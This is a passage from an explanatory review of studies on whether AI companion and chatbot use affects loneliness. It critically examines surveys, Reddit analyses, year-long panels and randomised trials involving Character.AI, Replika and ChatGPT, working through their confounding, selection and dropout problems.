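Isolation adds 10 points to loneliness. Before the app arrived, 60% of future users were isolated and 20% of future non-users, a difference of 0.4. So

observed slope = 0 + (10 × 0.4) = 4

In this example, users are four points lonelier than non-users (d = 0.4), even though the app has no effect on loneliness. This gap is about as large as the well-being gap in the Character.AI study. If the app had lowered every user's loneliness by two points, users would still be two points lonelier than non-users (4 − 2 = 2), so the app would look harmful even though it helped.

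The same formula gives a rough idea of how much network size could matter among the Character.AI users. Zhang and colleagues reported how the chance of seeking companionship varied with network size, but the formula needs the reverse, which is how much smaller the networks of companionship seekers were. Dividing by the variance of the yes-or-no answer converts one into the other:

0.03 / (0.118 × 0.882) ≈ 0.29 standard deviations smaller

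Each standard deviation of network size went with 0.49 points of well-being, so smaller networks would account for about

0.49 × 0.29 ≈ 0.14 points

of the 0.48-point gap. That leaves most of it unexplained. The rest could be an effect of companionship use, but it could also come from depression, shyness or anything else that the survey did not measure and that makes people both unhappy and keen on a chatbot's company.

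### Why adjusting for isolation is not enough

Researchers can compare users with non-users who are equally isolated. In the invented example, this removes the false gap entirely, because isolated people average 50 whether or not they use the app. But if the survey put one person in five in the wrong category, users would be 3.6 points lonelier than non-users among people classed as isolated, and 2.1 points lonelier among the rest. More than half of the false gap would remain. Two questions about confidants may well misclassify this many people, since someone can have four people to talk to but see them only once a year.

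Timing is a harder problem, because Zhang and colleagues measured network size at the same time as chatbot use, which may already have changed the network. Imagine a woman who had six confidants when she downloaded Character.AI and now has four because she talks to a character instead. Researchers who adjust for network size will compare her with other people who have four, so the comparison will leave out her loss of two confidants, which is the harm they want to detect. Without the adjustment, her result would be mixed up with those of people who had only four all along.

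Adjusting for intensity causes a similar problem. The intensity scale includes time spent, but also how many chatbots people can talk to about private matters and whether they would be sorry to lose them. Seeking companionship partly causes such feelings, so holding them constant means comparing someone who came for company with someone who came for fun and became just as attached.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of controls. For companionship users, it was 0.48 points when the researchers controlled for intensity, 0.28 when they controlled for disclosure instead, and 0.22 when they controlled for network size instead. Most of the drop from 0.48 to 0.22 seems to come from leaving intensity out, so it isn't good evidence that small networks explain more than half of the gap.

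A better approach is to measure people's networks before their use of AI companions changes. Folk and Dunn surveyed the same adults over 12 months, as PsyPost reported, and Zhang and colleagues later followed Character.AI users for a year. In trials, researchers go further by deciding who uses AI or who gives it up, as Zhao and colleagues did.

### People and feelings that surveys miss

The Character.AI study included only current users, so it can compare people who use chatbots for different reasons, but it cannot show whether Character.AI users as a whole are lonelier than people who have never used it. It also leaves out people who stopped. Someone who chatted to a character during a lonely summer and then made friends at a new job would probably not be in the sample, while someone who never made friends might stay on the app for years. The remaining companionship users would look unhappy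 even if the app had helped as many people as it harmed.

Studying only users can also create a link that does not exist in the wider population. If people join Character.AI either because they love role play or because they are lonely, and the two are unrelated, then most users who don't care for role play will be lonely, since they had no other reason to join. Companionship seekers will then look lonelier than role-players, even though people in the wider population who dislike role play are no lonelier than anyone else.

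The people who donated chat logs were a further self-selected group, who tended to be single, open with chatbots and lower in well-being. The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results. But their estimate used only age, gender, relationship status and length of use. It left out well-being and disclosure, so the correction may have missed that unhappier and more open users were more willing to donate.

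Another weakness of usage surveys is that people must remember and interpret what they did. Participants estimated their daily chatting time over the past week and picked one motive, although many had several. Someone who feels low may remember an evening of role play as a search for company, while a happier person remembers it as fun. Mood would then influence both the motive people report and their answers about how they feel, producing a link between the two.

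Only one of the six items on the well-being scale asked about loneliness ("I feel lonely"), and the published gap is for all six together. A difference of 0.48 points could mean that companionship users were about half a point worse off on every item, or that they were much lonelier but otherwise similar. Another item asked whether people give the respondent support and encouragement, which overlaps with the question about confidants, so part of the strong link between networks and well-being is built into the scale. A single answer also depends on the person's day and whether they will admit to feeling lonely, so scales with several questions are more reliable.

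### Matching Replika users with similar people

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relied mostly on Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. They found 3,451 people who had mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the main Replika forum, and collected their posts from across the site for a year before and a year after their first contribution to any Replika forum. They drew three comparison groups from forums about ChatGPT and similar assistants, forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and general forums about films and animals.

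To make the groups comparable, the researchers used each person's posting history to estimate the probability that they were a Replika user, called a propensity score. The score was based on how often people posted, which words they used, and how many of their earlier posts showed signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The researchers then compared Replika users only with people who had similar scores. This left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

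They then calculated the difference in differences:

effect = (users after − users before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Subtracting each group's earlier level removes fixed differences between the groups, and subtracting the comparison group's change removes anything that affected everyone, such as a gloomy winter. This design is a large improvement on the Character.AI survey because Yuan and colleagues could see how lonely people had sounded before they joined a Replika forum.

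Posts that sounded lonely became more common among Replika users relative to all three comparison groups, by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points, or about five more posts per thousand. Language suggesting suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 percentage points. They also used more language focused on other people, so not every change suggested withdrawal.

On the paper's measure of average change, Replika users' lonely language barely rose (+0.03), while it fell in the comparison groups (−0.30 to −0.47). The relative increase in loneliness therefore comes mostly from the comparison groups sounding less lonely. Suicidal language, however, rose among the Replika users themselves (+0.12).

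Replika could have kept its users from recovering as other people did, but matching people on one year of posts can produce the same pattern even if Replika had no effect. A film fan who wrote as many lonely posts in a year as a typical Replika user was probably having an unusually bad year, and would tend to sound better the next year. A Replika user with the same number may have been lonely for a decade and be less likely to improve. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because similar trends can have different causes.

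Matching also cannot remove differences that never appear in a post. Someone might join Reddit's Replika forum because of a divorce they never mentioned online. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that such life events could explain part of the change. Matching also dropped more than four in ten of the original Replika users, who may have been the most unusual. After matching, the largest difference between the groups was 0.23 standard deviations, which is below the usual limit of 0.25 but as large as many of the effects in this field.

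### What lonely language can show

The starting date in the Reddit study is a person's first contribution to a Replika forum, which may come months after they first used the app, so the "before" year may include some Replika use. People may also start posting because something has gone wrong. The researchers found their users through posts written between January 2023 and February 2025. Replika removed erotic role play during that period, which left some users in mourning. For anyone who joined a forum to complain about the change, the study would partly measure the effect of losing a companion.

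Yuan and colleagues identified lonely posts with software trained on a Reddit forum for lonely people, which was about 90% accurate in tests. Even at that accuracy, most of the posts it flags can be false positives if few posts are lonely. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 10 of them lonely, software that classified 90% of each kind correctly would flag 9 lonely posts and 99 others. Such errors cancel out between groups only if both groups keep writing about the same things. Joining a Replika forum gives people a reason to write about companionship and relationships, which could make their posts resemble lonely ones. The researchers collected entire posting histories and do not describe removing posts made in the Replika forums.

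Users' language can also change when their feelings have not. A man who had hidden his loneliness for years might write about it for the first time among people who understand, and the software would record a deterioration. Yuan and colleagues similarly suggest that an increase in grief language may show that users had begun to express and process difficult emotions. The same could be true of some of the lonely posts. This explanation is less comforting for suicidal language, which would be worrying even if the thoughts were not new.

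The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, and the interviews provide more direct evidence of displacement. One young woman with a partner said, "I don't really see the need for having a social circle." She had tried to put human contact first but usually ended up in bed, chatting to Replika. But a widowed man used a character to rehearse a conversation with a friend he had run out of things to say to. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that the effects depend heavily on context.

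### Users who are not especially isolated

Studies of forums and companion apps may exaggerate how lonely the typical user is, because these attract keen users. Even among the 404 regular users of AI companions in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, only 12% said they were drawn to the apps to cope with loneliness.

Surveys that include general assistants and people who use no AI for support change the picture further. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 adults in the United States and six European countries in November 2025. On average, 28.9% had used AI chatbots for emotional support, mostly ChatGPT. These users tended to be aged 25 to 44, well educated and of higher social standing. They were more likely than non-users to be married or have a partner, except in the United States, where non-users were more likely to be married.

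This does not prove that users were less isolated, because the survey measured neither loneliness nor network size. Non-users were more likely to be widowed, and widowed people are mostly old, so part of the difference in marital status probably arises because younger people use AI more. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people turn to AI mainly because they have nobody at home. Users most often wanted help with stress and anxiety (49.4%), while 30.2% wanted help with relationships and 17.6% wanted companionship to relieve loneliness. That last group was about 5% of everyone surveyed, close to the US estimates of companionship use.

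Shi and colleagues argue that many people drift into seeking emotional support from AI while using it for something else, such as writing a tense email to a colleague. Prior isolation could still explain who keeps seeking it, since a person with a sympathetic spouse has less reason to return to the chatbot.

People who already use AI socially also differ considerably in how attached they are to it. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 such adults in the United States and Britain, three quarters of whom mainly talked to general assistants. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. The table shows the five groups, from most to least attached. Closeness is how much people felt the AI overlapped with their own self, and both scores run from 1 to 7.

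| Profile in Sahandi and Banks's study | Share of users | Closeness to the AI | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 2.63 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 3.39 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 3.40 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 4.05 |

The most attached users were the least lonely, and those who felt no closeness to the AI were the loneliest. This looks like the opposite of the Character.AI result, but Zhang and colleagues compared people who came for companionship with people who came mainly for other reasons, while everyone in this sample used AI socially. A companion may relieve loneliness for people who find it rewarding, but not for those to whom it feels like a tool.

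The order could also arise because some people answer survey questions more favourably than others. The intimate-bonded group, only about 30 people, gave the AI an average of 6.95 out of 7 both for how enriching it was and for how useful it was. People who give such high ratings may describe their social lives favourably too. In any case, a person's profile explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, so how someone relates to an AI is a poor guide to how lonely they are. Weekly hours of use had no statistically significant link with loneliness.

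Users can have problems even if they are not very lonely. Sahandi and Banks describe earlier work by Liu and colleagues that sorted users of companion chatbots into seven types by their usage, loneliness and problematic use. Some types were lonely but used chatbots only lightly or moderately, while another was "fulfilled" but dependent. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes this last type as less lonely but scoring higher on problematic use.

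## What studies that follow users for a year show

Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether companion users were lonely before they started using the chatbot, which a single survey cannot. If a woman starts talking to a chatbot in spring and becomes lonelier in summer, that increase cannot be the reason she started, though something else could have caused both.

### What repeated surveys can separate

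Researchers often analyse repeated surveys with a pair of equations called a cross-lagged model:

loneliness later = *a* × loneliness now + *b* × use now

use later = *c* × use now + *d* × loneliness now

The terms *a* and *c* account for people's tendency to stay as they are. If *b* is above zero, heavier users go on to become lonelier than lighter users who were equally lonely at the start. If *d* is above zero, which can be true at the same time, lonelier people go on to use chatbots more.

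In this model, a lasting difference between two people can look like a change in one of them. Suppose that Ben usually scores 6 out of 10 for loneliness and talks to a chatbot most nights, while Dan usually scores 4 and never uses one. Researchers happen to reach Ben in a good week, when he scores 4, the same as Dan. Four months later, Ben is back at 6 and Dan is still at 4. Because the two men started with the same score, the model would link Ben's chatbot use to an increase in loneliness, even though nothing about his life has changed.

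Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing people with themselves, as the German study of couples did. With three or more surveys, they can estimate each person's usual level and study only departures from it. Ben would be recorded as two points below his usual level, then back at it, and researchers could test whether he is lonelier than usual after months in which he chatted more than usual. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied this method to 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 to 98, surveyed four times between 2011 and 2022. When people used the internet socially more than usual, they were later slightly less lonely (β = −0.07), but loneliness did not precede any change in use. The number of people they were often in touch with did not explain the link. The internet mostly connects people with other people, so the result is limited evidence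 about chatbots, but it suggests how small such effects can be.

Factors that change during a study can still mislead researchers. Depression, for example, could make someone chat more in April and feel lonelier in August, even if the chatting didn't cause the loneliness. Surveys four months apart will also miss relief that lasts only an evening.

### Four surveys in four countries

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), by Folk and Dunn, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. According to PsyPost, 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys, 979 answered all of them and 466 answered three. Half lived in Britain, and the average age was 40. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, which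 means many of these people were not looking for company.

When people's social chatbot use increased, they tended to report more "emotional isolation" four months later. This was a measure of loneliness based on a single question about how isolated people felt from others. People who felt more isolated also went on to use chatbots more. When Folk and Dunn repeated the analysis with a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again increased their chatbot use afterwards, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

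In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to the stability of the two measures. Feelings of isolation can shift within months, but a general sense of connection to others is closer to part of someone's self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to reshape in a year. She expects the changes to be "relatively subtle". The paper's abstract gives the direction of the links but not their size.

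Dunn's explanation is plausible, but chance could also produce one positive result and one null result. The answer to a single question contains a lot of random error, which usually hides a link rather than creating one, so the short measure doesn't discredit the finding. The number of links tested is a bigger concern, since each test could produce a fluke. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about drawing strong conclusions.

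If loneliness leads to chatbot use and chatbot use leads to loneliness, users could be caught in a vicious circle. How fast it turns depends on the size of both effects. Suppose that one standard deviation more loneliness raises use by 0.1 standard deviations four months later, and that use raises loneliness by the same amount. After eight months the circle has added

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 standard deviations

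to the original loneliness, which nobody would notice. With invented effects this small, the circle fades instead of accelerating. The real data also show no general spiral, because average social use of chatbots did not change significantly over the year. A small group could still have been getting steadily worse.

De Freitas criticised this panel, among other studies, for having no comparison group without AI. About seven in ten participants did not use chatbots socially at any given survey, so the panel did include non-users, but nobody had asked them to do something else. People who spent more evenings with a chatbot might also have become lonelier after as many evenings with Netflix, in which case the harm would come from staying in.

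### Breakups did not lead people to chatbots

Folk and Dunn also asked about moving home, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. According to PsyPost, none of these events preceded a rise in social chatbot use. That is surprising if companions stand in for partners, because people should want a stand-in most in the months after a breakup. In the Swiss panel, widowed people turned to their friends more, but there is no sign that newly single people turn to chatbots in the same way.

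People did not use chatbots more after a breakup. This null result is more convincing than most because their social connection did fall after breakups, so the surveys could detect at least one consequence of a breakup. The result also makes it less likely that breakups confound the link between loneliness and chatbot use by causing both.

The timing of the surveys may hide a short-lived effect, though, because each one asked about the previous four months. A man who broke up in January and confided in ChatGPT until March would report both in April, and by August his use might be back to normal. An analysis of changes by the next survey would miss the effect. The number of breakups may also be too small. If 3% of 2,000 participants broke up between two surveys, a handful of those 60 people taking up chatbots would be hard to tell from chance. The result is evidence against a large and lasting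 move from partners to chatbots, but it doesn't rule out a few weeks of confiding in one after a breakup.

### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang and colleagues studied much heavier users. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users between September 2024 and September 2025 and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. A quarter of those 439 (108) had stopped using chatbots. The odds of still using them nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in intensity of use at the start (odds ratio 1.95), but people who had come for companionship were no more likely than anyone else to still be using them.

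Among the 331 people still using the chatbots a year later, the number who described the relationship in social terms rose from 173 (52%) to 217 (66%). Intense early use also predicted more companionship use later (β = 0.32), even among people who started with the same main reason for using chatbots. This supports the idea that people can drift into using chatbots for companionship. However, the findings cover only people who kept using the chatbots, and those who found the characters dull had probably left.

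How intensely people used chatbots at the start had almost no direct link with their well-being a year later (β = −0.03, not significant), once the researchers had allowed for earlier well-being and current use. Current use did have a link. Early intensity predicted later intensity (0.42), and later intensity went with lower well-being (−0.08), so the path from one end of the year to the other is

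0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained engagement predicts lower well-being. But only the first step of their analysis spans the year. The second step, which links engagement to well-being, compares answers from the same questionnaire, so the same result could appear if people became unhappy in the eleventh month and then began chatting more.

One of the paper's checks points to this problem. The researchers simulated people's use between the surveys by blending their first and last answers, then tested each blend against final well-being. The link was negative for every blend, which they take as a sign that it is robust. But it was strongest when the blend was mostly final use and weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start, as one would expect if low well-being and heavy use simply occur together. The blends also contain no new information about the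 months between the surveys.

### Does less time with people explain it?

The most important claim in the follow-up is about chatbot use displacing time with other people. Participants reported how much time they spent with others in person over the past week, in six bands from under 10 minutes a day to over three hours. Heavier chatbot users reported less of this time, and people who reported less had lower well-being. The table gives standardised effects for three measures of chatbot use.

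| Chatbot use at follow-up | Link with in-person time | Link between in-person time and well-being | Link with well-being through in-person time | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship, from users' own descriptions | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Comfort in confiding | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The fourth column comes from multiplying the two before it. For intensity,

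−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This effect is very small. The spread of the six well-being answers implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so someone whose use is one standard deviation heavier would score about 0.03 points lower on a seven-point scale because of reduced contact. The link with in-person time is larger. If answers about time with people varied as much as those about time with chatbots, 0.17 standard deviations would be about a quarter of a band, or 15 minutes a day for someone who sees people for one to three hours. Being a man was linked slightly more strongly to low in-person time (−0.22) than heavy chatbot use was.

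Lower in-person interaction accounts for less than a third of the link between intensity and well-being. The part that runs through in-person time is about −0.02, and the remainder is −0.06. This conflicts with the abstract, according to which lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links with well-being. The remainder is not statistically significant, but that doesn't make it zero. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, it was −0.11 and significant.

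Even the small effect may not be displacement, because Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only at the follow-up. Nobody knows whether heavy users had cut back on seeing people or had always seen fewer. Zhang and colleagues also didn't adjust for initial well-being when they analyzed in-person time, although they did when they analyzed final well-being. For example, a man might take a remote job halfway through the year, lose his colleagues' company, and start chatting to a character in the afternoons. He would count as evidence for displacement even though the chatbot hadn't reduced his time with people.

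If AI companions displace friends, people who give them up should see more of their friends afterwards. The 108 people who had stopped can't be used to test this because there is no earlier measure of their in-person time. Even with that measure, they would need to be compared with people who never used the app, since conversation has been declining anyway. The Association for Psychological Science reports that in research by the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, before modern chatbots existed.

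The companionship question changed between the start of the study and the follow-up, but this does not affect the companionship measure in the table. At the start, participants chose one main purpose from four, while at the follow-up they rated each purpose separately. Someone who used Character.AI mostly for fun but also for company could therefore appear to have become more interested in companionship without changing. Measured this way, companionship had no significant indirect link with well-being. The measure in the table comes from users' own descriptions of the relationship, which they gave in answer to the same question both times. An AI model sorted the descriptions, and it matched two human coders on every category for 85% of a test sample of only 30 answers.

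### The people who did not come back

The follow-up lost 63% of its original participants, or 743 people. Most of them had not refused. About 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website that had recruited them, and

0.595 × 1,182 ≈ 704

so all but about 40 of the losses were people whom the researchers could no longer contact. More than nine in ten of the rest took part again.

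Participants who left the survey website differed from those who stayed. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intense chatbot use at the start, and 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher well-being. The follow-up therefore lost many of the heaviest users, whose chatbot use could displace the most time, and many of the happiest people, for whom chatbots may have done no harm. Single people were also more likely to return.

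To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues first estimated each person's probability of returning from what they knew at the start, including well-being, chatbot use and relationship status. They then converted the probability into a number called the inverse Mills ratio, the height of the bell curve at the matching point divided by the probability itself. For a person with a 20% chance of returning and another with an 80% chance, it is

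0.28 / 0.20 = 1.40

0.28 / 0.80 = 0.35

People who returned even though they were unlikely to do so probably had a reason that the survey did not record, such as a lot of free time. These people get a larger number, and including this number in the later analyses lets the researchers account for unrecorded reasons that also affect the outcome. They had used the same method, the Heckman method, for donated chat logs in the first survey, and here they improved it by including well-being.

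The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The best candidate here was the number of tasks a person had already completed on Prolific, since an increase of one standard deviation doubled the odds of returning. But people who fill in hundreds of surveys may also spend more of the day alone at a computer. Returners with a low predicted chance of returning reported more time with people than other returners did (β between 0.15 and 0.18), which fits this possibility. If survey work itself keeps people at home, the correction could distort the displacement result instead of improving it.

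Statistical correction also can't recover what happened to people who dropped out after the first survey. A user who became isolated in month six and a user who fell in love and deleted every app would both be missing, even though including them would shift the average in opposite directions.

### Attachment can form within weeks

Zhang and colleagues recruited only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month, so they could not observe how attachments begin. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied that early stage by giving existing users of Replika or Character.AI a new chatbot. It ran on GPT-4.1 and had no set character, only brief instructions to be a companion that listens and responds. Participants talked to it once a week for four weeks, and it could draw on their earlier conversations. They rated it on 22 measures they had already used to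 rate their own companions.

In the first week, participants felt almost as attached to the new chatbot as to their own, and the 0.30-point gap was not statistically significant. Hwang and colleagues think participants had carried over expectations from their existing companions. The gap widened to 0.79 points in the second week, as if the novelty had worn off, and narrowed to 0.24 by the fourth. Most other measures followed a similar course. But participants' sense that the relationship was special was still 0.81 points lower than with their own companions at the end.

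Dropout may account for some of the recovery. Participation fell from 110 people in the first week to 84 in the fourth, and people who disliked the chatbot had the most reason to leave. The smaller sample also made any remaining gap harder to detect. The researchers projected that most ratings would match after five to eight conversations, but they observed only four.

All the participants already had a companion, so a newcomer might take much longer to become attached. For experienced users, the result suggests that companions are partly interchangeable. Hwang and colleagues did not measure contact with other people, so they cannot say whether the new attachment reduced time with friends. The study does show that attachment can change a lot between surveys four months apart, let alone twelve.

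### How far the studies agree

A shorter study from China complicates the finding that chatbot use precedes loneliness. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, matched the answers of 1,200 students across three surveys about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also preceded greater anxiety about social situations, which preceded more loneliness. These opposing associations could help explain why studies of the overall effect disagree.

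Only students with plenty of support from people showed the drop in loneliness. That conflicts with the hope that companions help isolated people most, and with the survey of older adults in Guangzhou, where the link with lower loneliness was strongest among those with few human ties. Hu measured how supported students felt by chatbots, not how much they used them, so a student could score high after one good conversation. Hu also recruited whole classes without recording which class each student was in. Classmates tend to resemble each other, so treating them as unrelated can make weak results look stronger than they are.

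The best-supported finding across these studies is a selection effect, in which people who feel poorly connected go on to use chatbots more. Folk and Dunn found this with both of their measures, and it fits what many users say about why they started. The evidence that chatbot use then adds to loneliness is weaker, because it comes from one question in one exploratory panel, and Hu's results from students partly contradict it.

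The Character.AI follow-up shows that heavy users spend less time with people, but not that they used to spend more, so it doesn't establish that AI displaced that time. None of these studies reports whether users lost friends or stopped making new ones, the kind of change that marriage and parenthood bring. Researchers can test the effect of AI use on contact with people more directly by deciding which users stop, as Zhao and colleagues did.

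## What randomised experiments show

Nobody can assign people to marry, so studies of couples have to separate the effect of having a partner from the traits that make people likely to find one. But researchers can randomly assign people to use a chatbot for a month. Shy and outgoing people are then equally likely to get the chatbot, as are people whose marriages are failing in ways no questionnaire would reveal. The two groups are therefore equally isolated at the start, on average. This removes the misleading difference that can appear in surveys, where people have chosen for themselves whether to use a chatbot.

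One group can still end up with a few more lonely people by chance, though this matters less in large trials. Selection bias can also return after random assignment if people who dislike their task drop out, or if researchers leave some participants out of the analysis.

The meaning of a result depends on what the comparison group does. Suppose people who chat to a companion for a month become two points less lonely. If people who do nothing also improve by two points, the companion has no effect. If people who text a classmate improve by five, texting is a better use of the month, even if the companion helps more than doing a crossword.

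### Fifteen minutes with a companion

The best evidence that companions relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues. In one experiment, people recruited online spent 15 minutes on a single activity and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and after.

| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Change in loneliness |
|---|---|---|
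| Chatting to an AI companion | 54 | −6.8 |
| Chatting to another participant | 46 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | +4.9 |

The researchers concluded that the companion reduced loneliness about as well as a person did. But the groups were so small that the difference between the two has a margin of error of nearly seven points either way, judging by the reported test statistics. That is about as large as the drops in loneliness themselves, so either kind of conversation could be twice as effective as the other. The companion's lead over YouTube could also be due to chance. Its lead over doing nothing is much too large to be chance, but part of it arose because people who sat alone with their thoughts became lonelier. The human partner was a stranger from the same recruitment website, so the experiment does not compare a companion with a friend.

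A larger experiment tested which kind of chatbot reduces loneliness by giving 1,381 people one of three, all running on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion, but by only 2.1 with an assistant that gave no emotional responses. It did not fall with a chatbot that would only convert units, do sums and correct grammar. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71, 25 and 12 out of 100 respectively. Feeling heard appears to matter more than just having a chatbot to type to. These results support De Freitas's statement to Stanford Social Innovation Review that "even brief, synthetic interactions can provide emotional relief".

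The researchers also ran a week-long version, in which 314 people chatted to a companion for 15 minutes a day and 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 afterwards (d = 0.20), and scores after chatting were lower than the comparison group's over the whole week.

There was little sign that the relief lasted until the next day. If it had, the chatbot group should have started each session less lonely than the comparison group. But their average of 36.6 before chatting was no better than the comparison group's scores of 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days. Loneliness also fell from day to day in both groups, at least as fast among people who had no chatbot. The 2024 working paper said that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness" over a week. The abstract of the final version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*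 (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026), refers instead to "momentary reductions", which describes the data better.

People are also poor at predicting how a chatbot will affect them. In the first experiment, participants expected to feel lonelier after talking to the companion than they did. This is a problem for experiments in which people only imagine using a chatbot. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes two of these, by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria, with 167 and 350 university students. Students who imagined an emotionally intelligent chatbot reported better psychological well-being but less interest in seeing people offline than those who imagined a robotic one. Both differences were larger when the chatbot seemed to sit beside them in augmented reality. These results are students' predictions.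 No student in either experiment spent a week with the chatbot or stopped seeing a friend because of it, so "damaging" in the title is too strong.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting to Replika, an AI companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. The games were a good comparison because they also involved sitting alone and typing words into an app, so any difference would have to come from the conversation.

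At the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in how they rated their friendships and family relationships. But the trial was small. The smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, is roughly

2.8 × √(1/78 + 1/77) ≈ 0.45

where 78 and 77 are the numbers of people who finished in each group. An effect of 0.2, which is about what De Freitas and colleagues found straight after a chat, would probably have gone unnoticed.

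The groups did differ in how much people wanted company. After one week, Replika users averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale of wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and word-game players averaged 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by the third. The Replika users' greater wish for company is evidence against Bloom's argument that a chatbot could end the loneliness that sends people to their friends, but it is weak evidence because Guingrich and Graziano did not record whether anyone acted on that wish.

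Replika was also less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered a follow-up survey (22%) had kept using it, compared with 40 of the 65 word-game players (62%). Most people given a companion in an experiment apparently do not want to keep it, which limits how much it could affect their friendships.

### A month in which everyone had a chatbot

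Larger trials have mostly compared one way of using a chatbot with another. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to an expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

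Over the four weeks, participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less (a coefficient of −0.02 for each). The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, and Fang and colleagues suggest holidays or the season as possible causes. Socialising fell across the groups, so the fall is not evidence against personal conversations in particular.

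Press reports have usually focused on heavy users. People who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier (0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and depended more on the chatbot emotionally (0.10). These are correlations, like those from a survey, even though they come from a randomised trial. The researchers assigned people's topics and whether they typed or spoke, but not how long they chatted, which ranged from an average of one minute a day to 28. Someone whose plans fell through, for example, might well have chatted for longer and seen fewer people.

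Even the comparisons between groups are not fully free of selection effects. People who used voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed (−0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the expressive one), and those given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (0.03). But Fang and colleagues adjusted these figures for daily use, which the assignment had already changed. People who typed averaged a little over four minutes a day, compared with just over six for the expressive voice. Six minutes a day was therefore typical for someone using that voice but unusually keen for someone typing. Adjusting for use treats these two people as alike, which brings back some of the selection that random assignment had removed.

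Fang and colleagues also randomly assigned voice users a male or female voice, and one result is relevant to the comparison with romantic partners. People whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier (0.17) and more emotionally dependent on it (0.16). These differences were larger than any between the main groups. The analysis was exploratory and examined many traits, so the finding could be due to chance, but it would be easy to test again.

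### Warmer chatbots and more flattering ones

If companions affect people by behaving like friends, a chatbot that behaves more like one should have a larger effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal activity of the chatbot's language model to produce five levels of relationship-seeking behaviour. At the highest level the chatbot joked, disclosed things about itself and claimed to have feelings, and at the lowest it was cold and formal.

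Warmth improved people's mood after each conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, though this benefit shrank over the month. It had no detectable effect on their social health, a score that combined loneliness with social connection. Warm and cold chatbots differed by 0.04 standard deviations on this score (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). This null result is far more informative than the one for Replika because the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect of warmth.

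The trial does not rule out that talking to a chatbot has an effect, because every participant talked to one. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but they did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparing them has the same weakness as comparing users with non-users in a survey.

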